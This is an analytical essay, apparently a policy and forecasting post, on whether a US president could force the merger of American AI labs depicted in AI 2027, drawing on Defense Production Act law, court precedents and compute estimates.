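Some readers doubt that any government would show such restraint. In a comment on AI Futures Project's announcement, one said that AI 2040 leaves out the most obvious political response, a government takeover of the companies. The reader argued that AI companies are unpopular, that a takeover is an easy campaign promise to explain, and that a government convinced that superintelligence is dangerous would hardly leave it in private hands. Plan B partly covers this possibility, but only as a project against China. A takeover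 driven by voters' anger at the companies could come much earlier than the merger in AI 2027, and the government might have no plan to use the chips for faster research.

### Tabletop exercises and RAND's scenarios

Scenarios can show how a merger could happen, but they are little use for estimating how likely one is. RAND, an American policy research institute, wrote eight scenarios that include both centralized and decentralized development of AGI. Its researchers chose them to cover different possibilities, so the share of scenarios with a single developer does not indicate how likely that outcome is.

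Tabletop exercises seem more promising because the players, not the authors, decide what happens. AI 2027 does not report how often players merged the labs in its 25 or so exercises. Another game, Intelligence Rising, has at least four major players, who may be countries such as the United States and China or companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games they had run over four years. They saw players repeatedly make international agreements and then struggle to keep them, and saw how much depended on cybersecurity.

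If players had merged the labs in 5 of 25 games, the standard 95% confidence interval for the merger rate would run from about 7% to 41%, and it would apply only to further games with the same rules and similar players. If they had merged the labs in none of the 25, a true rate as high as 11% would still be consistent with the result.

The design of a game also affects whether a merger happens. If Google and Microsoft are separate players, a merger leaves one of them with little to do for the rest of the game, which gives players and facilitators a reason to avoid it. If one player represents the whole American industry, the labs have in effect merged before the game starts. Other features make a merger too easy. The player who acts as president can order one in a sentence, without facing lawsuits from investors or waiting for engineers to connect the chips. People who volunteer for such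 games have often thought about AI races already, and may have read the scenarios that the games are supposed to test.

An organizer could learn more about motives by running the same crisis with two, three and five American labs, and recording when the president first considers a merger and what the lab heads demand in return. This would test the bargain in AI 2027 more directly than counting mergers, although the players would still have to guess what the law allows.

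## Whether the Defense Production Act could force a merger

Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a US president can decide which customers a company must serve first and, in a shortage, how the company may use its facilities. The act no longer lets the president seize those facilities. A president could probably use the act to get one developer a large amount of compute within weeks, but somebody would have to pay the normal price, and the rival companies would continue to exist. The merger in AI 2027 goes further, so it depends heavily on the rivals' consent.

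### What the act allows

The act has three working parts, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes in detail. Title I covers priority orders and allocation, Title III covers financial incentives, and Title VII contains definitions and several separate powers.

The president can use a priority order to require a company to accept a federal contract and fill it before its other orders. A contractor that holds such an order must place priority orders with its own suppliers. If the Pentagon gave priority to OpenBrain's defense contract, OpenBrain could place a priority order for computing capacity with a cloud company, which would have to serve OpenBrain ahead of rival labs that rent the same chips. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier has ten working days to accept or reject an order with the highest rating.

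Allocation is a stronger power. In a shortage, officials can order a company to stop making a product, stop using certain facilities, or switch them to another purpose. To control how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its defense needs in a less disruptive way. Advanced AI chips would probably pass this test during a close race with China. But presidents have hardly used allocation since the Cold War. One exception was in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) restricted exports of masks and gloves.

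Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production. Most recent uses of the act take this form. In October, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Two weeks later, the president formally declared shortfalls in energy production a risk to national defense (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

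Title VII allows officials to demand information from companies and provides for voluntary agreements. Competitors who cooperate under a government-approved agreement gain a defense against antitrust lawsuits. The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs." President Trump used these words in a June 2026 memorandum on munitions and supply chains, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Such agreements can take months to arrange. FEMA's agreement with medical suppliers took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared the pandemic a national emergency.

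Writers with very different politics agree that the act is broad. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow calls the act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention." In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026), the law professor Dan Farber writes that it seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control." A court would therefore probably accept that frontier AI concerns national defense. It is harder to say whether the act contains the particular power a president wants to use.

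### The lost requisition power and the expiry date

The original 1950 act gave the government the power to requisition property, which a hostile merger would need. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed only three of the act's seven titles in 1953. It let the requisition power expire, along with the powers to set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit. The Military Selective Service Act still contains a narrower seizure power, for use against a producer that refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. That law concerns articles and materials that Congress has authorized for military use, so it fits a munitions plant much better than an AI lab.

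The remaining parts of the DPA are temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law moved the expiration date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed that law in early September. As of December 5, 2026, the act is in force, but it will expire in less than a week unless Congress extends it again. Using it to force a merger in November 2027 would require at least one more extension.

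Four sections of the Defense Production Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They provide for voluntary agreements, protect companies from liability when they obey orders under the act, bar wage and price controls unless Congress approves them, and address foreign investment. If the rest of the act lapsed, a president could no longer force companies to accept priority orders but could still approve an agreement among willing companies.

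A House bill, which a committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend the act to September 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could restrict the president's discretion. The restriction would be mild in a race with China, however, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own.

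### The AI 2027 merger, one act at a time

In AI 2027 the president "uses the DPA" to combine the labs, but this phrase covers several separate acts with very different legal support.

| Act | Nearest power | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Close a rival's AGI project | Allocation | Arguable if chips are scarce, but there is no power to dissolve the company |
| Run OpenBrain's work on a rival's chips | Priority orders and allocation | Fairly good, at normal prices and while the defense need lasts |
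| Transfer ownership of datacenters | None since 1953 | Needs a willing seller or a new law |
| Impose a token price | None | Price controls need approval from Congress |
| Move staff to OpenBrain | None | Priority orders exclude employment contracts |
| Let former rivals plan together | Voluntary agreements | Good if the companies and officials all agree |

The best precedent for closing a project comes from gold mining. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to more useful work. The board acted under a wartime law with allocation powers much like those in Title I. The mine owners demanded compensation, but in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. A president could similarly argue that five trailing AGI projects waste chips the country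 needs. The argument would be weaker for banning the research itself, because a rival might try to continue with a few chips that nobody else wanted.

Running OpenBrain's work on the rivals' chips has the firmest support, but it would be expensive. Judging by the scenario's figures, the merger moves roughly 25 million H100-equivalents to OpenBrain. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, they would cost about $36 billion a month, more than the $30.4 billion the Pentagon requested for all its DPA activities in all of fiscal year 2027. The rules stop suppliers from charging more for a priority order than for a comparable ordinary one, but they also let suppliers insist on their regular terms of sale. Neither rule would lead to the token payments described in AI 2027.

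A president has even less power over the researchers. Title VII provides for a reserve of industry executives whom officials can call into government service, but its members are volunteers. An engineer at a closed lab could retire, start a company or move abroad. Losing engineers may matter less in November 2027, when AI systems do all of OpenBrain's research, than in an earlier merger, but OpenBrain would still want people who know how the other labs' datacenters work.

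### The steel mills and the duty to pay

A president could ignore the limits of the DPA and claim the power to seize the datacenters directly. President Truman tried something similar in April 1952, during the Korean War. With steelworkers about to strike, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the power to seize the mills.

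When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the DPA's requisition title was still in force, but government lawyers told the Court that its procedures were too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. That title is now gone, so a president in 2027 would be in a weaker position than Truman. The president in AI 2027 also plans a more drastic use of the property, giving the rivals' chips to their competitor, whereas Truman left the steel companies' own managers in charge of the mills.

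Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case, in which he wrote that a president has the most power when acting with permission from Congress and the least when acting against its will. Opponents of a merger would point out that Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953 and has kept a ban on price controls. The president's lawyers could reply that letting a power expire is different from forbidding its use. That reply is reasonable, but at best it would put the president in the uncertain middle ground between Jackson's two extremes.

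A president can combine whole companies very quickly when Congress has authorized the seizure in advance. President Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917 under a law passed the year before, and the seizure took effect two days after his proclamation. The government then ran competing railroads as a single system, which is about as close as American history comes to the merger in AI 2027. Congress did not settle how to pay the owners until three months later. The scenario's speed is therefore plausible, provided Congress has passed a similar law for datacenters by then.

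Without such a law, the outcome could depend on how fast the courts act. A federal judge ruled against Truman about three weeks after the steel seizure, and the Supreme Court did so within eight weeks. On that schedule, a court could undo a merger in November 2027 by January, before OpenBrain regains its lead in the story. But courts can be much slower. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not authorize tariffs, about a year after President Trump first imposed them under that law. A year's delay would cover most of the takeoff in AI 2027. Much would then depend on whether a judge halted the merger while the case continued, which judges may hesitate to do if the government warns that China is about to win.

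The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation even when it takes private property lawfully, including when it diverts the property to someone else's use. During the First World War, the government requisitioned power at Niagara Falls for war production, depriving a paper mill of water it had a right to use. The Supreme Court ruled in 1931 that the government had to pay the mill's owner. Moving a rival's computing capacity to OpenBrain looks much more like this case than like the closing of the gold mines.

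The government's duty to pay owners would probably not slow a merger, because owners usually cannot block a taking that Congress has authorized and must sue for payment afterwards. But they would be entitled to the market value of their property, which might be far more than the hardware cost if chips were very scarce. Taxpayers would eventually owe this money unless the owners agreed to accept less.

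### How much the rivals' consent changes

In AI 2027 the heads of the rival companies do accept less, and they join the merged project instead of suing. This answers much of the legal objection. The Supreme Court could rule on the steel mills because the steel companies had sued, and willing sellers have no reason to. The AI companies could also start by leasing their chips to OpenBrain and settle ownership later, so an ordinary contract could achieve most of the merger's effect on research within weeks.

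The DPA would then serve mainly to protect the people who had agreed. Its liability section shields companies that obey orders under the act from claims for damages, even if a court later finds an order invalid. A lab that shut down its service to make room for OpenBrain could use this protection if customers sued. Its directors might also want a formal order so that they could tell shareholders they had no choice. This would explain why the president in the story invokes the act even after reaching a deal.

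Even if a few chief executives consented, they would normally need approval from their boards and shareholders to sell most of their companies' assets. The law does not allow directors to give away valuable property just because the chief executive has received a good position elsewhere. Many of the assets also belong to other companies. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI was moving from joint ownership of datacenters toward leasing capacity. Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, and Google had just invested $10 billion in Anthropic. A president who wanted to merge the real American labs would have to bargain with their owners, lenders and landlords.

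Because the legal basis for compulsion is weak, executives whose lawyers expected to defeat a seizure could demand far more than token payments for their consent, even if they liked the idea of a merger. They might settle for less if they feared that a court would rule too late, or that the president could hurt their companies in other ways. The weak legal basis largely rules out the government's August plan in AI 2027, which is to take the datacenters despite their owners' resistance. The November deal remains possible, but its low price looks implausible.

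### Two attempts to use the act on AI companies

In October 2023 President Biden made the first real, though modest, use of the DPA against AI developers. He used its information powers to require companies to report on the training and safety testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times AI 2027's estimate for GPT-4, and on their ownership of large computing clusters. Critics argued that a law about defense production did not justify regular reports on commercial AI. The courts never decided whether they were right, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent rule.

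Such reports would help a government plan a merger, because the government would first need to know who had which chips. But each company would still control its own compute after filing them.

The second attempt was a threat against Anthropic in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that if the company did not agree by February 27, he would invoke the DPA or declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in defense work. Grantham-Philips (2026) explained the law to news readers the day before the deadline in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

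In the legal publication *Lawfare*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguished between two orders the Pentagon might give. It could demand the existing model without Anthropic's usage restrictions, or it could demand that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Rozenshtein thought the first demand had better legal support. Anthropic could still argue that the government was ordering something the company did not sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon's two threats against the company contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

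Anthropic did not give way, and the Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the DPA. Instead, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. By then the administration wanted access to Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, and Transformer reported that the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies use it despite the supply chain risk designation.

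The Pentagon had asked only for different terms on a product it was already buying, which is much less than a merger, and it still chose not to test the act in court. One reason may be that it had other suppliers. OpenAI and xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful governmental purpose, and Google later did the same. The government can punish one company by buying from another, but it would lose that option if it merged them.

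The dispute is weaker evidence of what a president would do in a real emergency. The Pentagon was arguing over contract terms in February 2026, while the president in AI 2027 believes that China is about to catch up in a race for superintelligence. A president who believed that might accept a much greater risk of losing in court.

### Current policy favors several supervised companies

Officials have since found that they can influence AI companies without using a specific law. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. According to Transformer, officials worried that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more customers and the government at the same time. Priority orders are meant for the second problem, but the White House made a request instead. It had no specific authority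 to block the release, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

Companies have reason to comply with the requests because the government can retaliate. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official and member of the president's AI task force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate. Such threats could push a company toward a merger that the DPA cannot compel. Export controls can cut a developer off from foreign customers and so reduce what it earns by staying independent, but they do not transfer its chips to another developer.

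The administration has also bought shares in many companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40, in industries that include chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy. The first purchase, in August 2025, was a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which made the government its largest shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants already promised to Intel. A Senate defense panel has proposed limits and an oversight board for the Pentagon's investments, according to Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

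If the government held similar stakes in several AI labs, it could vote for a merger, and the other shareholders might trust it to protect the value of their shares. But a stake of about 10% is far from a controlling one. The government could also own part of every lab for years while the labs kept competing for chips, customers and researchers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a clearer sign that the government expects several AI companies to keep running their own projects. Companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31,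 2027. The White House also drafted a memo in the spring directing agencies to use multiple AI providers, which would make little sense if the government were preparing to back only one.

Supervision could still make a later merger easier. Auditors and officials would learn how each lab works and which security measures it has, and executives would get used to taking instructions from Washington. In AI 2027, contracts and security rules also come before the merger. But the president in that story favors one company, whereas the real government has signed up six on similar terms and shows no settled preference.

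Forecasters have published little on the probability of nationalization. The nearest figure is the 8–15% for AI 2040's Plan B, which is not the probability of a merger. A more useful forecast would give separate probabilities for the government buying shares in a leading lab, ordering a lab to put federal work first, and placing several labs' chips under one developer. Only the last is a forced merger, and current law and policy make it much harder than the other two.

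## How much computing power one developer would gain

Even if a president found a legal way to combine the labs, the merged project might not get the computing power it has in AI 2027. In that scenario, OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, a 2.5-fold gain. Estimates published in 2026 suggest that combining the five largest American labs would give the leader about 38%, which is a smaller share but a larger gain (about 3.5-fold). In the first weeks, the leader could probably use only some of its new chips, so the gain might be closer to 1.8-fold.

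### The forecast behind the merger

*Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The projection assumes that each year chips become 1.35 times as efficient and factories make 1.65 times as many. The main limits on production are high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor.

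The forecast then divides the chips among the companies that use them, whether they own or rent them. It assumes for illustration that OpenAI will be the leader. The table compares these shares with estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, based its estimates on financial filings, the labs' disclosures about electrical power, and its own analysis of datacenters.

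| Developer | Forecast share of world compute, end of 2027 | Estimated compute, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Estimated share of running chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20% | 1.74 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 16% | 1.58 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 11% | 1.19 | 7% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 9% | 0.62 | 4% |
| Meta's AI lab | 6% | 1.00 | 6% |
| All five | 62% | 6.13 | 38% |

*Compute Forecast* gives two figures for xAI, 9% as an owner of chips and 12% as a user, even though it assumes that xAI uses only chips it owns. The table uses 9% because with that figure all users' shares add up to about 100%. China's AGI developers have another 12%, and most of the rest belongs to smaller users in the United States and elsewhere.

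By this forecast, OpenAI's four rivals would have 42% of the world's compute at the end of 2027. The merger in AI 2027 moves 30 percentage points of the world's compute to OpenBrain, or about 70% of those rivals' share, so the scenario already allows for chips that OpenBrain cannot use.

The scenario's figure for the whole United States also looks sound. In AI 2027, American companies hold 70% of the world's AI compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says around 75% of high-performance AI compute was on American soil in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute.

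### The gain with recent shares

The latest estimates that cover all five labs are for the end of 2025. By then manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 18 million in AI 2027's forecast, but some of them were still in storage or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five labs' share of the running total would be 38% in the first case and 51% in the second.

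If OpenAI, the leader, had received all the compute of the other four labs, its compute would have grown 3.5-fold, from 1.74 million H100-equivalents to 6.13 million. This gain does not depend on the world total. OpenAI's true starting figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, which would put the gain between 3-fold and 4.5-fold. If only 70% of the rivals' compute moved, as in AI 2027, the gain would be 2.8-fold.

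The gain also depends on which lab the president chooses. Anthropic would have ended up with about five times its own compute, because it started with less. Merging labs of equal size multiplies the chosen lab's compute by the number of labs. A close race therefore makes the gain larger, but it also makes a merger harder to negotiate.

Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute this year, and Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some analysts expect each company to have 5–6 gigawatts of datacenter capacity by the end of the year. Merging just these two companies' compute would then give one developer roughly twice what either has alone.

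Merging the labs would not by itself have given one developer half of the world's running chips in 2025, unless new chips took as long as six months to install. Half of the 16 million running chips would have been 8 million, nearly 2 million more than the five labs used. The government could have sought the rest from Google and Meta, which use many of their chips outside their AI labs. Based on estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), these other uses took about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, though this includes chips that Google rents to Anthropic. Around half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and perhaps half of Meta's runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta's advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year, so if the government took those chips, Meta's shareholders could lose much more than an AGI project.

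But the labs' share of world compute is growing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and that this share grows by a third each year. After two years they would have 36%, compared with the 31% that *Compute Forecast* projects for them at the end of 2027.

The total number of chips may also exceed the forecast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, total sales would reach roughly 135 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, about a third more than the forecast. Both the merged developer in AI 2027 and everyone else would then have more chips than in the story.

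### Research chips and customer chips

How much a merger would help research depends on how many chips the merged developer diverts from serving customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving customers. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

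Suppose each of the five labs used half of its compute for research. Pooling only the research halves would still give OpenAI 3.5 times as much research compute as before, without shutting down any products. If the merged developer instead kept only OpenAI's products running and used all of the other labs' chips for research, it would have six times as much research compute as OpenAI had before.

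That extra gain would be expensive because customers pay for much of the compute. Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year by the end of March 2026. Without those customers, the government or OpenAI's investors would have to pay the rivals' cloud bills. Closing Anthropic's products would also interrupt the versions that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer to their own customers.

In AI 2027 this choice matters less. *Compute Forecast* projects that the leader will use only 13% of its compute for customers in the last quarter of 2027, down from about 30% in 2025. Even if the merged project used all of its new chips for internal work, OpenBrain's compute for purposes other than serving customers would rise 2.7-fold, only slightly more than its total compute would.

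### China's actual share

In AI 2027, China has 10% of the world's compute, and DeepCent controls most of it. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies actually owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to a later estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses customs records and Chinese production data, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China.

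China's share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 comes to 1 to 2 million. OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million. The five American labs together had roughly three to six times as much as all of China, so OpenBrain's fivefold advantage after its merger is realistic. But no Chinese developer is close to DeepCent's position, because China has not combined its AI companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others still develop their own models.

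China's large datacenters are also much smaller than those in the story, where the development zone at Tianwan has 5 million H100-equivalents by August 2027. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 81,000, 7% as many as the world's largest datacenter, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The fictional zone is about 35 times that size.

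China's domestic chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, and only about 11% even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home. Imported chips could matter more, since Nvidia was preparing in April 2026 to export its H200 chip to China.

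This weakens the case for a merger to stay ahead in hardware. Several American companies already each have about as much compute as all of China, or at least a large fraction of that amount. The president in AI 2027 acts because DeepCent has nearly caught up in software, partly by stealing a model, and a country with few chips could still do that.

### Chips of different makes

Two pools of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents could run very different numbers of AI researchers. To convert a chip to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. This calculation leaves out the speed of the chip's memory and of its connections to other chips, both of which matter when an AI agent is working. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a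 year, while their computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

Software is a more immediate problem. Engineers tune training code to a particular chip design, so code written for Nvidia's chips does not automatically run at full speed on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. They have to rewrite parts of it and test the results, because a small numerical error can spoil a long training run.

Epoch AI's documentation shows that the American labs use different chips. OpenAI and SpaceXAI use mostly Nvidia chips. Google's own TPUs provide about three quarters of its computing power. Trainium chips draw about half of the electricity in Anthropic's share of the datacenters, and TPUs and Nvidia chips draw the rest. AMD chips provide about a fifth of the computing power that Meta owns.

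If OpenAI took over its rivals, the chips most like its own would be the Nvidia chips at Meta and SpaceXAI. These come to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a third of what the four rivals have, assuming that Meta's AI lab has the same mix of chips as the rest of the company. With only these chips, OpenAI's compute would rise 1.8-fold, compared with 3.5-fold if it could use all the rivals' chips. The 1.8-fold estimate is deliberately low, since Anthropic and Google also have some Nvidia chips, and OpenAI has signed deals to use AMD and Trainium chips.

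Anthropic would be better prepared for a merger. It already runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so its engineers have done much of the necessary work. This shows that one developer can use a mixed fleet, though Anthropic built its fleet over several years rather than receiving most of it in one month.

In AI 2027, DeepCent's engineers need a month or two, with help from the stolen Agent-2, to make efficient use of the company's mixed chips. If OpenBrain needed equally long after its merger in November, it would have full use of the new chips in December or January. This would still fit the story, in which OpenBrain regains a modest lead by February 2028. OpenBrain might need less time, because its AI is much better than Agent-2 by then and the chips in the United States are probably better documented. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented,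 and unstable."

The scenario's discount for unusable American chips is permanent. A more realistic version would also include a temporary discount while engineers adapted the code, so the gain would start below twofold and grow. OpenBrain's original chips would keep working in the meantime, so it would lose only the additional progress from the new chips.

### Distance, security and existing tenants

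After a merger, the chips stay in their existing datacenters, which are spread across the country and in some cases abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that together have an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, an average of about half a percent each. At that size, the merger in AI 2027 would involve nearly 60 sites.

Distance matters most for large training runs, because the chips must constantly exchange results. *Compute Forecast* estimates that in 2024 OpenAI could not have done a run much larger than 100,000 H100s, because its other chips were in different providers' datacenters with no fast connection between them. A merged developer would face the same problem on a larger scale.

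Most of its work would not need such connections, however. *Compute Forecast* predicts that in the last quarter of 2027 the leader will use only 20% of its compute for training runs. Another 35% will go to experiments, 22% to producing artificial training data and 6% to running AI researchers. A developer can divide these last three tasks among distant sites, as China's companies do in the story.

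Security is harder to add to a working datacenter than to plan from the start. A project guarding against Chinese spies would need to check the staff, inspect the equipment and control every outside connection. Some datacenters also have other tenants. SpaceX, for example, has agreed to rent capacity in its Colossus datacenters to Anthropic, Google and the startup Reflection AI while its own lab uses the rest. A merged project would have to move the outside tenants elsewhere or accept the risk of keeping them.

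These rental deals also provide the best evidence that large blocks of chips can change hands quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI counts Colossus 1 as Anthropic's by the middle of that year. However, Anthropic already used Nvidia chips like these, and SpaceX was willing to rent them out. The deal was also small compared with the transfer in AI 2027, where OpenBrain gains roughly 25 million H100-equivalents, about 90 times Colossus 1's total.

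Even with these obstacles, taking over chips that are already running is much faster than adding new ones. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and later cut this to weeks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that building a typical large American datacenter takes about 24 months from approval to the first running chips, although the first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took only 13. A president who ordered new datacenters in November 2027 would probably not have them before 2029.

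### How many months of growth a merger is worth

The leading labs are adding chips so fast that even a large merger would add only as much compute as several months of ordinary growth. *Compute Forecast* projects that the leader's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 2.5-fold gain would take ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.4 = 0.75 years, or nine months.

The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. It also includes a 1.8-fold gain, which assumes OpenAI can use only its rivals' most similar chips, and a 3.5-fold gain, which assumes it gets all of the other four labs' computing power.

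| Growth per year | 1.8-fold gain | 2.5-fold gain | 3.5-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold: worldwide sales of computing power since 2024 | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 3-fold: OpenAI's spending on compute | 6 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 3.4-fold: AI 2027's forecast for the leader | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 4-fold: OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's spending | 5 months | 8 months | 11 months |

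Spending is an imperfect measure of how much compute a company has. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a company's compute can grow faster than its budget. But Epoch AI notes that chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 because labs were competing for a limited supply. The table is based on the assumption that these two effects cancel out.

A merger that gives a developer nine months' growth in compute does not by itself give it nine months of AI progress, because developers normally improve their algorithms in that time too. But the merged developer gets its chips almost at once. In a takeoff lasting about a year, a company that had to wait nine months for the same chips would get them when most of the takeoff was over.

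A merger also uses up a source of future growth. In *Compute Forecast*, the world's compute grows 2.25-fold a year, and the leader grows faster only because its share rises about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a leader with 20% would reach 50% in a little over two years without a merger. After a merger, OpenBrain could no longer take chips from most of its American competitors, so it would grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Its advantage over an unmerged OpenBrain would shrink a little every month, but too slowly to matter much in a one-year takeoff.

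A government could also add new money to a merger, as Aschenbrenner's project would. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a national project with funding comparable to the Apollo program could reach about 27 million H100-equivalents and do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and ten times the largest training run in AI 2027. After its merger, OpenBrain has more chips than the national project would, roughly 42 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, it could do the same training run in about four and a half months, but only if it used all of its chips for that run.

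## What AI 2027's forecasting models say about a merger

The takeoff model published with AI 2027 gives the leading company no new chips, so it can't be used to calculate how much a merger speeds up research. The effect in the story is therefore based on judgment. The same group's later model includes compute, and its equations suggest that 2.5 times as much compute would make research roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. In a takeoff as quick as the one in AI 2027, a merger in November would save about two months.

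### Four milestones and the time between them

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates how long the leading company would need to reach superintelligence. It divides the path into three gaps between four milestones. The table gives the median estimates.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only time to the next milestone | Progress multiplier | Calendar time to the next milestone |
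|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder in AI research | 4 years | 5 | About 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far surpass the best human AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | About 2 months |
| Superintelligence | Far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task | – | 2,000 | – |

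To count as a superhuman coder or researcher, an AI must also be efficient enough that the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its best person. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best human researcher as that person is above the median researcher.

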